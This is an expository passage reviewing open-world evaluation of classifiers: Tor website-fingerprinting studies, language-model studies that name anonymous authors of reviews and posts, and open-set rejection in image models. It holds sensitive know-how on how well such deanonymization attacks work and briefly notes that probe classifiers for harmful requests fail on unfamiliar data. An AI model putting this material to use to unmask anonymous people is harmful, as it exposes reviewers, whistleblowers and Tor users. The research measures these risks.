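Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, proposed a measure that makes this ratio explicit. A classifier can raise three kinds of flag:

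- A *true positive* is a monitored visit that it assigns to the right page.
- A *wrong positive* is a monitored visit that it assigns to a different monitored page.
- A *false positive* is an unmonitored visit that it assigns to any monitored page.

In these terms, precision is:

π = *N*<sub>TP</sub> / (*N*<sub>TP</sub> + *N*<sub>WP</sub> + *N*<sub>FP</sub>)

Testers usually report rates. The true-positive rate (recall) and the wrong-positive rate are shares of the *N*<sub>P</sub> monitored visits, while the false-positive rate is a share of the *N*<sub>N</sub> unmonitored visits. Writing each count as a rate times its number of visits, and dividing top and bottom by *N*<sub>P</sub>, gives *r-precision*:

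π<sub>*r*</sub> = *R*<sub>TP</sub> / (*R*<sub>TP</sub> + *R*<sub>WP</sub> + *r* × *R*<sub>FP</sub>), where *r* = *N*<sub>N</sub> / *N*<sub>P</sub>

Here *r* is the number of unmonitored visits per monitored visit, so the base rate is 1/(1 + *r*). The table gives results per 100 monitored visits for one classifier with a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 0.5% and no wrong positives.

| *r* | Unmonitored visits | True positives | False positives | Precision |
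|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

Applying the same formula to the 2018 classifier's open-world rates gives a precision of about 98% at the ratio used in its test and about 12% at *r* = 1,000.

The classifier in the table would need a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, to get back to 95% precision at *r* = 1,000. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a test with 20,000 unmonitored visits would produce about one false positive, and chance could easily make it none or three. When a test yields fewer than ten false positives, Wang substitutes a cautious upper estimate of the rate. In one example, two false positives in 50,000 visits give a precision of 90%, but the cautious estimate gives only 70%.

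Wang tested six earlier attacks at *r* = 1,000, which corresponds to 100 sensitive pages that each receive one visit in 100,000. The best had a precision of 1.4%. A second check, which rejected the classifier's answer when it looked doubtful, raised precision to 78% but reduced recall, which Wang allowed to fall as low as 20%. Wang considers this a good trade for an attacker, because people return to the same pages and an attacker who misses one visit may catch a later one.

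Wang also found that, with *r* held fixed, a larger open world did not reduce precision. Up to a point it helped, because the classifier had more examples of what to reject. Wang therefore disputes earlier researchers' conclusion that the attack could not work in a large open world. They had seen performance fall when they added unmonitored sites to their tests, but adding those sites had also raised *r*.

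### A test against real Tor traffic

Most open-world tests have used automated browsers for the unmonitored visits too, but a script that loads popular home pages may be a poor substitute for real Tor users. In *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) used real users' traffic for the unmonitored visits. They ran a guard relay in Canada and recorded the timing and direction of users' cells, without storing addresses or trying to learn the destinations. For the monitored visits, their own computers in Canada, Australia and Britain repeatedly loaded 103 pages from sites ranked just below 10,000th in popularity. They collected more than 800,000 traces in total, including those from later experiments.

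The researchers discarded about 99% of the real users' connections, mostly because they were too short to be any of the monitored pages. Keeping them would have made the classifiers look more accurate, since short connections are easy to reject.

The table gives precision at *r* = 10 (a base rate of 9%), followed by recall. The laboratory data come from Sirinam and colleagues.

| Classifier | Laboratory data | Trained on Australian visits, tested on Canadian | Trained and tested on both |
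|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting (2018) | 95.1% / 94.0% | 95.6% / 92.2% | 97.9% / 96.6% |
| Tik-Tok (2019) | 94.7% / 89.6% | 90.1% / 84.4% | 98.0% / 94.8% |
| k-fingerprinting (2016) | 86.1% / 79.1% | 71.7% / 30.7% | 97.0% / 91.5% |
| Robust Fingerprinting (2023) | 96.9% / 95.8% | 8.9% / 3.1% | 98.0% / 96.8% |
| Holmes (2024) | 97.0% / 93.1% | 17.6% / 0.4% | 95.0% / 95.6% |

Deep Fingerprinting did about as well against real background traffic as it had in the laboratory. The guard's main advantage over an internet provider is that it can tell a user's simultaneous connections apart. With those connections merged, as a provider would see them, the classifier still had 93.6% precision and 90.5% recall in the Australia-to-Canada test.

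The two newest classifiers were the best on the laboratory data but nearly useless when the attacker trained in one country and tested in another. They rely heavily on timing, which varies by location: a round trip to the guard relay took 223 milliseconds from Australia and 68 from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting uses only the order of incoming and outgoing traffic. An attacker who relied on the laboratory ranking would have chosen one of the worst classifiers, although researchers often defend laboratory tests as a fair way to compare methods even if the absolute scores are too high.

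Other changes did weaken the attack. After six months without retraining, Deep Fingerprinting's recall fell from 95% to 58% and its precision from 98.5% to 83.6%, because the pages had changed. Tor has also introduced Conflux, which splits a page load between two guards. An attacker who ran one of them had 55.8% precision and 28.7% recall in the Australia-to-Canada test. However, a guard with a much faster connection than the other receives more of the traffic. When the attacker's guard had a 128-millisecond advantage, Robust Fingerprinting reached 88% recall at a 0.5% false-positive rate. Conflux doesn't hinder an internet provider, which sees the traffic to both guards.

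The strong results in the table depend on *r* = 10. Shadbeh and colleagues chose that value because good classifiers are hard to tell apart at *r* = 1, and they also report results for higher values. At *r* = 100 and a recall of 90%, Deep Fingerprinting's precision was 53% after training on 2,000 unmonitored traces and 80% after training on 20,000, because the larger training set cut the false-positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%. At *r* = 1,000, the formula gives a precision of about 31% for a false-positive rate of 0.2%.

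Even *r* = 1,000 may be too low for an attacker who watches everyone. Shadbeh and colleagues estimate that at most one visit in 10,000 goes to any of 100 monitored pages, which they use to show that few real users would have opened one by chance. At *r* = 10,000, the same classifier's precision is about 4%. A stricter threshold would raise it. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which the classifier reached in one test, and an assumed recall of 75%, precision would be 60% at *r* = 1,000 and 13% at *r* = 10,000. The attack is therefore a serious threat to someone the attacker already suspects of using the monitored pages, but it is much less useful for finding such people among many users.

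### Holding out whole services

Deep Fingerprinting trained on thousands of examples of unmonitored traffic. Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026), in *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, tested classifiers that had no such examples. These classifiers identify the type of service behind encrypted traffic, such as chat, email or video, on Tor and three other anonymity networks. The researchers removed one service from training, included its traffic in the test, and repeated this for each service.

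The table shows the results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The score is Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each service, then averages across services.

| Network | Closed world | Open world, forced to choose | Open world, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 78.5% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| I2P | 88.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| FreeNet | 95.9% | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| ZeroNet | 89.8% | 66.4% | 69.6% |

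The closed-world scores were 22 to 43 points higher than the forced scores. Some of that gap comes from the test design, and its size depends on how much held-out traffic the testers mix in. All the traffic came from a single 2020 dataset.

Saleem and colleagues let the classifier reject any input on which its confidence was below a threshold. This failed on I2P, where average confidence was 92.9% for unknown services and 92.3% for known ones, so no threshold could separate the two groups. On FreeNet, the classifier labelled 88% of the held-out video traffic as web browsing, with an average confidence of 98%. Rejection worked better on Tor, where confidence averaged 68% for unknown services and 81% for known ones, and it recovered 8.5 points.

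### What open-world tests still leave out

In the *Reality Check* study, real people supplied the unmonitored traffic, but scripts made the monitored visits, loading one page at a time without interruption. Shadbeh and colleagues argue that these scripted visits are enough to show a danger, because Tor Browser makes its users look alike and deletes their cookies, and many sensitive pages, such as guides for protesters, are static. They accept that the scripts don't reproduce parallel tabs, interrupted loads or pages that change for each visitor.

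Testing an attack on real visits to monitored sites requires knowing which sites users visited. Jansen, Wails and Johnson (2024), in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting*, collected this data at exit relays, where the destination is visible, and irreversibly scrambled the site names. They recorded 13.9 million connections to 1.14 million sites over 13 weeks in 2023, and 80% of the sites appeared only once. Among sites with enough data to compare, the median site accounted for about one trace in 2,000. The median site accounted for one trace in 100 in one scripted dataset and one in 250 in another, so those datasets make the attacker's task too easy.

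With these traces, even closed-world scores are much lower. In *CELLSHIFT*, Jansen (2026) tested Deep Fingerprinting on the 100 most popular sites and found 46% accuracy, or 70% after correcting the training traces for the difference between what an exit and a guard observe. The test included no other sites, so the shortfall from 98.3% must have other causes, such as the variety of real browsing. Jansen then trained separate classifiers for 200 popular sites and tested them on later traffic, with sites appearing as often as people really visited them. Depending on the training method, median precision was 19 to 30% and median recall was 22 to 66%. Tuning for precision while keeping recall at or above 20% raised the best median precision to 49%.

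*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same genuine traces to compare 11 attacks on 100 monitored sites. The best attack had a precision of 50.3% at *r* = 1 and 36.3% at *r* = 5. If both figures come from the same threshold, Wang's formula implies about 80 wrong positives and 19 false positives for every 100 true positives at *r* = 1. Most errors at that ratio would then be confusions between monitored sites, which a closed-world test on real visits would also have caught.

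These results are hard to reconcile with the high scores in *Reality Check*. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that the labels explain much of the difference. An exit relay reveals only the site, so one label covers many different pages, whereas they trained their own classifiers on many examples of specific pages. This explanation is plausible, and an attacker could train the same way. But nobody will know how well that works in practice until someone tests it on real visits with page labels, which Shadbeh and colleagues name as the next step.

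An experiment by Song, Mekala and colleagues suggests that classifiers trained on scripted browsing can fail on traffic from real people. For *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), they paid 30 people to browse 20 modern websites, including YouTube and Amazon, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Classifiers that scored up to 98% when trained and tested on scripted browsing scored below 10% on the participants' traffic, although every site was in the reference set. Accuracy also fell by more than 30% when classifiers were trained on some participants and tested on another. It is unclear whether any of this traffic went through Tor, so the figures may not carry over exactly. An attacker could improve accuracy by training on simulated browsing. When Song and colleagues had language models imitate different kinds of user, training on that traffic raised accuracy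 on the participants to above 80%, at about $10 per gigabyte instead of $35 for human browsing.

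## Naming the author of an anonymous text

Someone who wants to know who wrote an unsigned text, such as a peer review or a forum post, often has no list of suspects, or has one that omits the real author. Yet researchers in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, long tested their programs mostly on closed lists, which always include the author. *Breaking the Closed-World Assumption in Stylometric Authorship Attribution* (Stolerman, Overdorf and colleagues, 2014) proposed adding a second step, in which the program checks whether the most likely suspect plausibly wrote the text and can reject the match. This method had an F1 score (precision and recall combined) of 0.87 out of 1 when the author could be missing from the list. Ordinary programs did about as well only when the list was closed.

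Several studies from 2026 tested whether language models could name the author of an anonymous text. The tests ranged from choosing among a few names to naming the author without a list of candidates.

### Five names, one of them right

Double-blind review hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other so that an author's reputation doesn't sway the verdict. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked whether a reviewer who suspected a few people of writing a paper could use a language model to identify the author. They gave two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, each paper's title and abstract along with five names: the paper's last author and four other people. In the main test, the other four worked on closely related topics. The papers dated from 2024 and 2025, and the models' training data ended in 2023.

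The model ranked the five names and gave each a confidence score. Gloire and Mitra then formed a "suspect set", the smallest group of top-ranked names whose scores add up to at least a chosen level. If the scores are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 and the level is 0.5, the set contains the first two names. At that level, Qwen's sets averaged 1.95 names and included the true author 61.6% of the time. A random set of the same size would include the true author 39% of the time. Qwen ranked the true author first in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing.

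The score depends partly on who the wrong candidates are. When the four wrong candidates could come from any field of research, Qwen ranked the true author first 68.5% of the time, since it could rule out a biologist as the author of a paper on machine learning.

Gloire and Mitra also compared the models with twenty graduate researchers, who ranked the true author first only 11% of the time. Qwen's result is almost four times as high, but the researchers did worse than chance. They ranked the true author last in 39% of cases, about twice the rate expected by chance, so something in the task seems to have misled them. Chance is therefore a better baseline than the researchers, and Qwen's result is roughly double that baseline.

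The true author was always among the five candidates, and the model had no way to answer "none of these". If all of a reviewer's hunches are wrong, the suspect set will still contain about two people, none of whom wrote the paper. Gloire and Mitra tried asking the models for a name without giving them a list, but dropped the idea because the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse.

### Longer lists

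The more candidates there are, the less likely any guess at a text's author is to be right. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested three models by giving them a text and the candidates' names but no samples of the candidates' writing. The accuracy of the best model, Google's Gemma, fell from 43.3% with three candidates to 8.0% with fifteen. Random guessing would fall from 33.3% to 6.7%, so most of the drop comes from the longer list, and Gemma did little better than guessing in either test.

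A method that actually recognises people loses much less accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches. Before searching, the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts.

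A language model condensed each account's posts into a short profile, and the program retrieved the 100 profiles most similar to the LinkedIn one. A second model picked the best match or none, and a third checked the choice and assigned it a confidence score. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that 90% of the program's answers were right. The table shows the share of people the program found at that precision, with and without the second and third models.

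| Accounts in the pool | Full method | Similarity search only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |

The last row comes from a line that Lermen and colleagues fitted to the measured results. For the full method it is:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log<sub>10</sub>(*N*), where *N* is the number of accounts

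The full method therefore loses about nine points with each tenfold increase in the pool, and the simple search loses about fourteen. The two methods are ten points apart with 10 accounts and almost 29 points apart with 89,000, so a test on a short list would have missed most of the difference.

### When the author is not on the list

When the true author may not be among the candidates, a program has to determine whether the author is there as well as pick the right person. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) reports one figure for each task, which keeps *A* and *B* in the accuracy formula separate.

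*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined the two in one score. Its agent measures features of news articles, such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation, and passes them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, which judges whether two texts share an author. In the targeted test, the agent had up to 500 earlier articles by each target journalist. Half the test articles were by these journalists and half were by unrelated authors. With one target, the agent's F1 score was 0.827, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. Its score fell to 0.595 with three targets and 0.363 with ten.

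An even split between articles by the target and articles by others makes the agent look more precise than it would be if the target wrote few of them. If its precision and recall for one target were both 0.827 on that split, it would wrongly flag about 17% of the articles by others. At the same error rates, if the target wrote only one article in a hundred, fewer than one flag in twenty would be right.

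In the Hacker News searches, every person had an account in the pool, which Lermen and colleagues describe as a best case. They dropped this condition in an experiment on Reddit. They split users' comments into earlier and later profiles, a year apart, and tried to match the earlier profiles to a pool of 10,000 later ones. About 5,000 of the earlier profiles had a match in the pool, and another 5,000 had none.

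Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, the program would find at least 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. By the arithmetic used for Tor traffic, this requires no more than about one false alarm per million searches without a match. A test with 5,000 such searches can't measure a rate that low, so the figure must rest on a threshold at which the test produced no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 5,000 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about six in 10,000. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%, and it would reach 90% only if about 6% of searches had a match. The experiment still shows that the program can reject searches without a match, since it found 9% of the matchable users without naming anyone in the 5,000 searches that had no match.

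### Asking for a name without a list

In their open test, Zhang and Zhang gave the agent only an article, so it had to find candidate authors itself. It shortlisted twenty journalists using web search and the model's knowledge. The shortlist included the true author 1.2% of the time, and the agent never identified anyone correctly. The researchers then supplied a database of journalists and their earlier articles, deliberately leaving some authors out. The shortlist now included the true author 78.1% of the time, but the agent ranked that person first for only 7.8% of all articles and in the top three for 15.6%.

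Lermen and colleagues had far more success with an agent that searched the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News accounts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. These users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links for the test, but users who had posted them may have been less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous. The agent also had each user's whole posting history.

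*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether newer models could name the author of a single text without a list of candidates, web access or writing samples. The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5, named the right person. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct.

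| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2, without texts flagged as AI-written | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference (ICML) | 15,136 | 55.5% | not tested | 48.8% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0% | 56.3% | 41.2% |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2% | 57.3% | 34.7% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
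| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 31.8% | 16.8% |
| Published peer reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% |

A model could score well on such a test if it had seen the same texts, with their authors' names, during training. To guard against this, Desai and colleagues used ICML reviews and private reviews whose writers had never been publicly identified. One of the researchers had access to the ICML reviews because he had co-chaired the conference's programme, and the private reviews came from the six people who wrote them. The other texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 came out later, but its knowledge ends in June 2026. Both models did better on the two sets of unpublished reviews than on the stories and Reddit comments, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their scores.

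The models could also have guessed the author from the topic. When Opus 5.5 saw only the title and abstract of a reviewed paper, it named the reviewer 2.0% of the time, compared with 28.4% when it read the review itself. The topic was a much stronger clue to who wrote a paper. On 34 papers that a detector judged human-written, Opus 5.5 named a co-author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text.

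Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged 770 of the published peer reviews as AI-written. On these, all six models tested named the right reviewer only 1 to 4% of the time. The prompt asked for a human author, but an AI had supplied much of the wording and perhaps some of the content. Fable 5.2's 39.3% accuracy on published reviews therefore applies to only about half of them. Having an AI paraphrase a human's text gives less protection because the person's ideas remain. On the private reviews, paraphrasing cut Opus 5.5's accuracy from 41% to about 16%.

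Even without a list, a model can hardly name someone it has never learned about, so the people it has learned about are in effect its reference set. Desai and colleagues measured this by having the models rate their familiarity with each name. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as unknown and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, it identified 2% of comments by users who hadn't posted in that forum during the previous year and 69% of those by users with more than 500 posts. The 55.5% therefore applies to reviewers for a leading conference, many of whom publish a lot, and is weak evidence of how well a model could identify a nurse who reports misconduct at a hospital.

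### What the closed tests got right

The last column of this table gives the share of wrong answers when the system named someone. The figure for Desai and colleagues is approximate because a few answers named nobody.

| Test | Candidates | Can the right name be missing? | Result | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloire and Mitra | 5 | No | 42% ranked first | 58% |
| Zhang and Zhang, targeted | 1 to 10 | Yes, for half the articles | F1 of 0.83 to 0.36 | Depends on the share of unrelated articles |
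| Zhang and Zhang, open | Shortlist of 20 built by the agent | Yes | 7.8% ranked first | 92% |
| Lermen and colleagues, pool | Up to 89,000 | No, except in the Reddit experiment | 55% found in the largest pool | 10%, set by the threshold |
| Lermen and colleagues, web | No list | No | 67% found | 10% |
| Desai and colleagues | No list | Yes, if the model doesn't know the author | 21 to 56%, depending on the texts | About 73% on recent public texts |

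Opus 5.5 named a co-author of 53% of papers from only the title and abstract, without a list of names to choose from. The first two studies in the table suggest that models need such a list, but both used older models. Gloire and Mitra's models, which were given the same material as Opus 5.5, gave unusable answers without a list, and Zhang and Zhang's agent got nothing right until it had a database. Opus 5.5's task was easier in other ways, since it gave two names and any co-author counted, and 34 papers from one field are a small sample. But even if only its guess at a senior researcher counts, it was right 41% of the time, close to Qwen's accuracy with five names to choose from.

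The closed test had shown that a title and abstract contain clues to the author, which was a fair warning to anyone relying on double-blind review. A list of candidates still helps. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 ICML's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy in attributing 2,000 of the conference's reviews rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. But most of its success didn't depend on the list, and the models are improving quickly. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

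### The person wrongly named

An author whose paper was rejected might use one of these models to find out which reviewer to blame. If the model is wrong, suspicion falls on someone who never saw the paper. That person may find it hard to clear their name, since they have no equivalent of an alibi.

The prompt told the model that the author had to be on the list of reviewers, but some reviewers had protected their privacy by opting out of the list, so the right name was missing for about 16% of the 2,000 reviews. These 318 or so reviews account for about two thirds of the answers that weren't correct. The list made the model more accurate overall, but any name it gave for one of these reviews was bound to be wrong and to shift suspicion onto a colleague who hadn't opted out.

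Discarding answers below a confidence threshold reduces false accusations. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%. The 25% threshold would be useless with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave at least that confidence in 72% of its answers and was right in only 7% of those. Fable 5.2's 87% would probably fall on a collection of texts with fewer authors it can identify.

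Lermen and colleagues likewise let their web agent decline to answer. When they ran it on interviews with 33 scientists whose names had been withheld, it offered a name for 11. The researchers judged nine of these right, though they couldn't fully verify them, and two wrong.

The number of people wrongly named also depends on the wording of the prompt. In their main prompt, Desai and colleagues told the model to give its best answer even when unsure. On a sample of 500 published reviews, Fable 5.2 named someone 442 times and was right 134 times, which left 308 wrong names. When a shorter prompt only asked who wrote the text, the model named someone 294 times and was right 128 times. That was six fewer correct names and 142 fewer wrong ones.

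## Classifiers given inputs unlike their test data

A standard classifier cannot leave an author unnamed, because its last step divides all of its confidence among the classes it learned in training. A language model can do so when the prompt allows it.

### Why a classifier always picks a class

An image classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

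*p*<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) / [exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*z*<sub>*K*</sub>)]

Here *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the logit for class *i*, and *K* is the number of classes. The classifier picks the class with the largest *p*, and developers usually treat that number as its confidence. The sum covers only the known classes, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to the input belonging to none of them.

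Suppose a classifier can label images only as cat, dog or horse, and someone gives it a photograph of a fox. The fox doesn't closely match any of them but looks most like a dog, so the logits are 1 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for horse. Their exponentials are 2.7, 54.6 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so "dog" gets 54.6/58.3, or 94%. This figure estimates the chance that the picture shows a dog, given that it shows a cat, a dog or a horse.

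| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Horse | Highest probability | Highest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7 | 10 | 6 | 94% (dog) | 10 |
| Fox | 1 | 4 | 0 | 94% (dog) | 4 |
| Hyena | 8.8 | 9 | 8.7 | 39% (dog) | 9 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the dog and the fox get the same probabilities even though every logit for the dog is six points higher.

The simplest way to add rejection is to set a threshold on one of the last two columns. The *maximum softmax probability* rule rejects an input if its highest probability is too low, and the *maximum logit* rule rejects it if its highest logit is too low. With a threshold of 50%, the first rule rejects the hyena but accepts the fox. With a threshold of 7, the second does the opposite. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended the logit rule. Images from unknown classes tend to produce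 weaker responses inside the network, and softmax removes much of that information.

More elaborate methods also miss some outside inputs. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. A technique designed to estimate the network's uncertainty assigned very low uncertainty to some of the clothing and high uncertainty to some of the digits.

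### How researchers score rejection

The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen outside input, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on the share of outside inputs, so it is convenient for comparing methods but hard to translate into errors in use.

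A second measure, *FPR95*, is the share of outside inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Neither measure shows whether the system labels known inputs correctly. The *open-set classification rate* does, as *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) explains. It plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of outside inputs that it accepts, over all thresholds.

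*TriScore* (2026) compares many rejection methods on four standard tests. In each test, the classifier learns some of a dataset's classes, and images from the remaining classes serve as outside inputs. The number in each test's name is the number of known classes.

| Test | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, logit | Outside inputs accepted (FPR95), softmax | Outside inputs accepted (FPR95), logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
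| MNIST-6 (handwritten digits) | 0.961 | 0.977 | 12% | 9% |
| CIFAR-6 (small photographs) | 0.855 | 0.847 | 70% | 75% |
| CIFAR-50 (small photographs) | 0.805 | 0.821 | 55% | 54% |
| TIN-20 (small photographs) | 0.717 | 0.736 | 65% | 65% |

The logit rule has the higher AUROC on three of the four tests, but the differences are small. A rule with an AUROC of 0.85 can still accept most outside images. On CIFAR-6, both rules accepted at least 70% of them at a threshold that kept 95% of the known images, so *B* in the accuracy formula would be at most 30%.

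### The case for closed-world scores

Closed-world accuracy would still be useful if the classifiers that score best on known classes were also the best at rejecting unknown ones. On the standard small benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-world accuracy and AUROC (1 would be a perfect straight line). The opposite result was plausible, since a classifier that fits its training classes very closely could be worse with anything else. They tested the softmax rule and two versions of a method designed for open-set recognition, training each on five different selections of known classes per dataset.

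Some of that correlation must come from the datasets, because digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to reject. In a second experiment, Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem by using image classifiers of several designs that were all trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested the classifiers on two sets of 1,000 other classes. The "hard" set contained the classes closest in meaning to the known ones, and the "easy" set contained the most distant. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among models of a single design, the ResNet family, it was 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy set.

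Theory gives some reason to expect this. With unlimited data, common training methods produce a *calibrated* classifier, one that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A more accurate classifier may be closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better warning. The argument is only suggestive, because calibration concerns inputs from known classes.

Vaze and colleagues also put the correlation to practical use. They took the ordinary softmax classifier, which earlier papers had used as a weak baseline, and improved its closed-world accuracy with longer training and more varied training images. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, its AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827, and to 0.830 with the logit rule. Two of the best specialised methods had scored 0.793 and 0.782. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition could therefore have come from better ordinary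 training.

Rejection can work poorly even when the correlation is high. A ResNet-50 classifier with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet's known classes had an AUROC of 0.787 on the easy unknown classes and 0.728 on the hard ones. Vaze and colleagues warned that open-set models are "far from perfect" and that nobody should rely on them alone in practice.

The same pattern appears in other fields, with both weak and strong classifiers. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a classifier of epileptic seizures that was right only 55 to 74% of the time on known types. Its AUROC on unknown types was 0.55 with the softmax rule and 0.64 with a related one. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) compares two programs that recognise cows by their noses. On cows in the database, they ranked the right animal first 99.5% and 99.9%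 of the time. When false matches for unknown cows were limited to one in a thousand, they identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known ones. The program that did better on the closed-world test also did better here, by a wider margin. Both open-world figures are somewhat optimistic, because the testers chose the thresholds using the test data.

### New test images from the same source

A classifier can also be given unfamiliar images of classes it was trained on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images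 and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000, all from known classes.

| Model | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

All the models lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Even the best CIFAR-10 model made almost three times as many errors on the new images. But the order of the models barely changed, and straight lines fitted the results well:

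CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are greater than 1, so models that scored one point higher on the old test scored, on average, more than one point higher on the new one. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation for the drop, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over many years. Such tuning should have made the newest models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest candidate images, the models nearly recovered their original scores.

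Researchers have since found similar straight lines for many other changes in image data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that anyone who knows the line can predict a model's accuracy on the changed data from its ordinary score. But to find the line, someone first has to test several models on labelled examples of the changed data.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) examines classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. All scored above 98% on data like their training data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other data. Their scores on the familiar data were too similar to predict which would lose the most accuracy.

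### When better classifiers don't reject better

The link between accuracy and rejection also turned out to be weaker than Vaze and colleagues' results suggested. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) pointed out that earlier researchers had often compared networks of different designs and sizes. A larger network might be better at both classifying and rejecting inputs, however the two are related. They therefore compared 56 networks of a single design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. They tested each network with 21 ways of detecting outside inputs on eight collections of outside images.

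Among models no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), the more accurate ones also tended to detect outside images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and detection. The correlation was −0.08 among models above that accuracy and 0.04 across all models. Methods that raise accuracy above the standard level, such as blending training images together, compress the network's internal representations and narrow the range of its highest logits, so known and outside images overlap more.

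A correlation of −0.08 is close to zero, so on average the extra accuracy from these training methods did little harm, but it didn't help either. Some detection methods, however, lost a lot of performance on the most accurate models, while others lost none. A developer who adopts a new training method therefore needs to retest rejection with the detector the system will use.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Vaze and colleagues' largest gains came from improving a weak classifier, and Krumpl and colleagues also found that rejection improves over that range. The near-perfect correlation among ResNets came from comparing networks of different sizes, a variation that Krumpl and colleagues deliberately excluded. Closed-world accuracy seems to be a fair guide to rejection when one classifier is much better than another, but a poor one when two good classifiers differ only in how they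 were trained.

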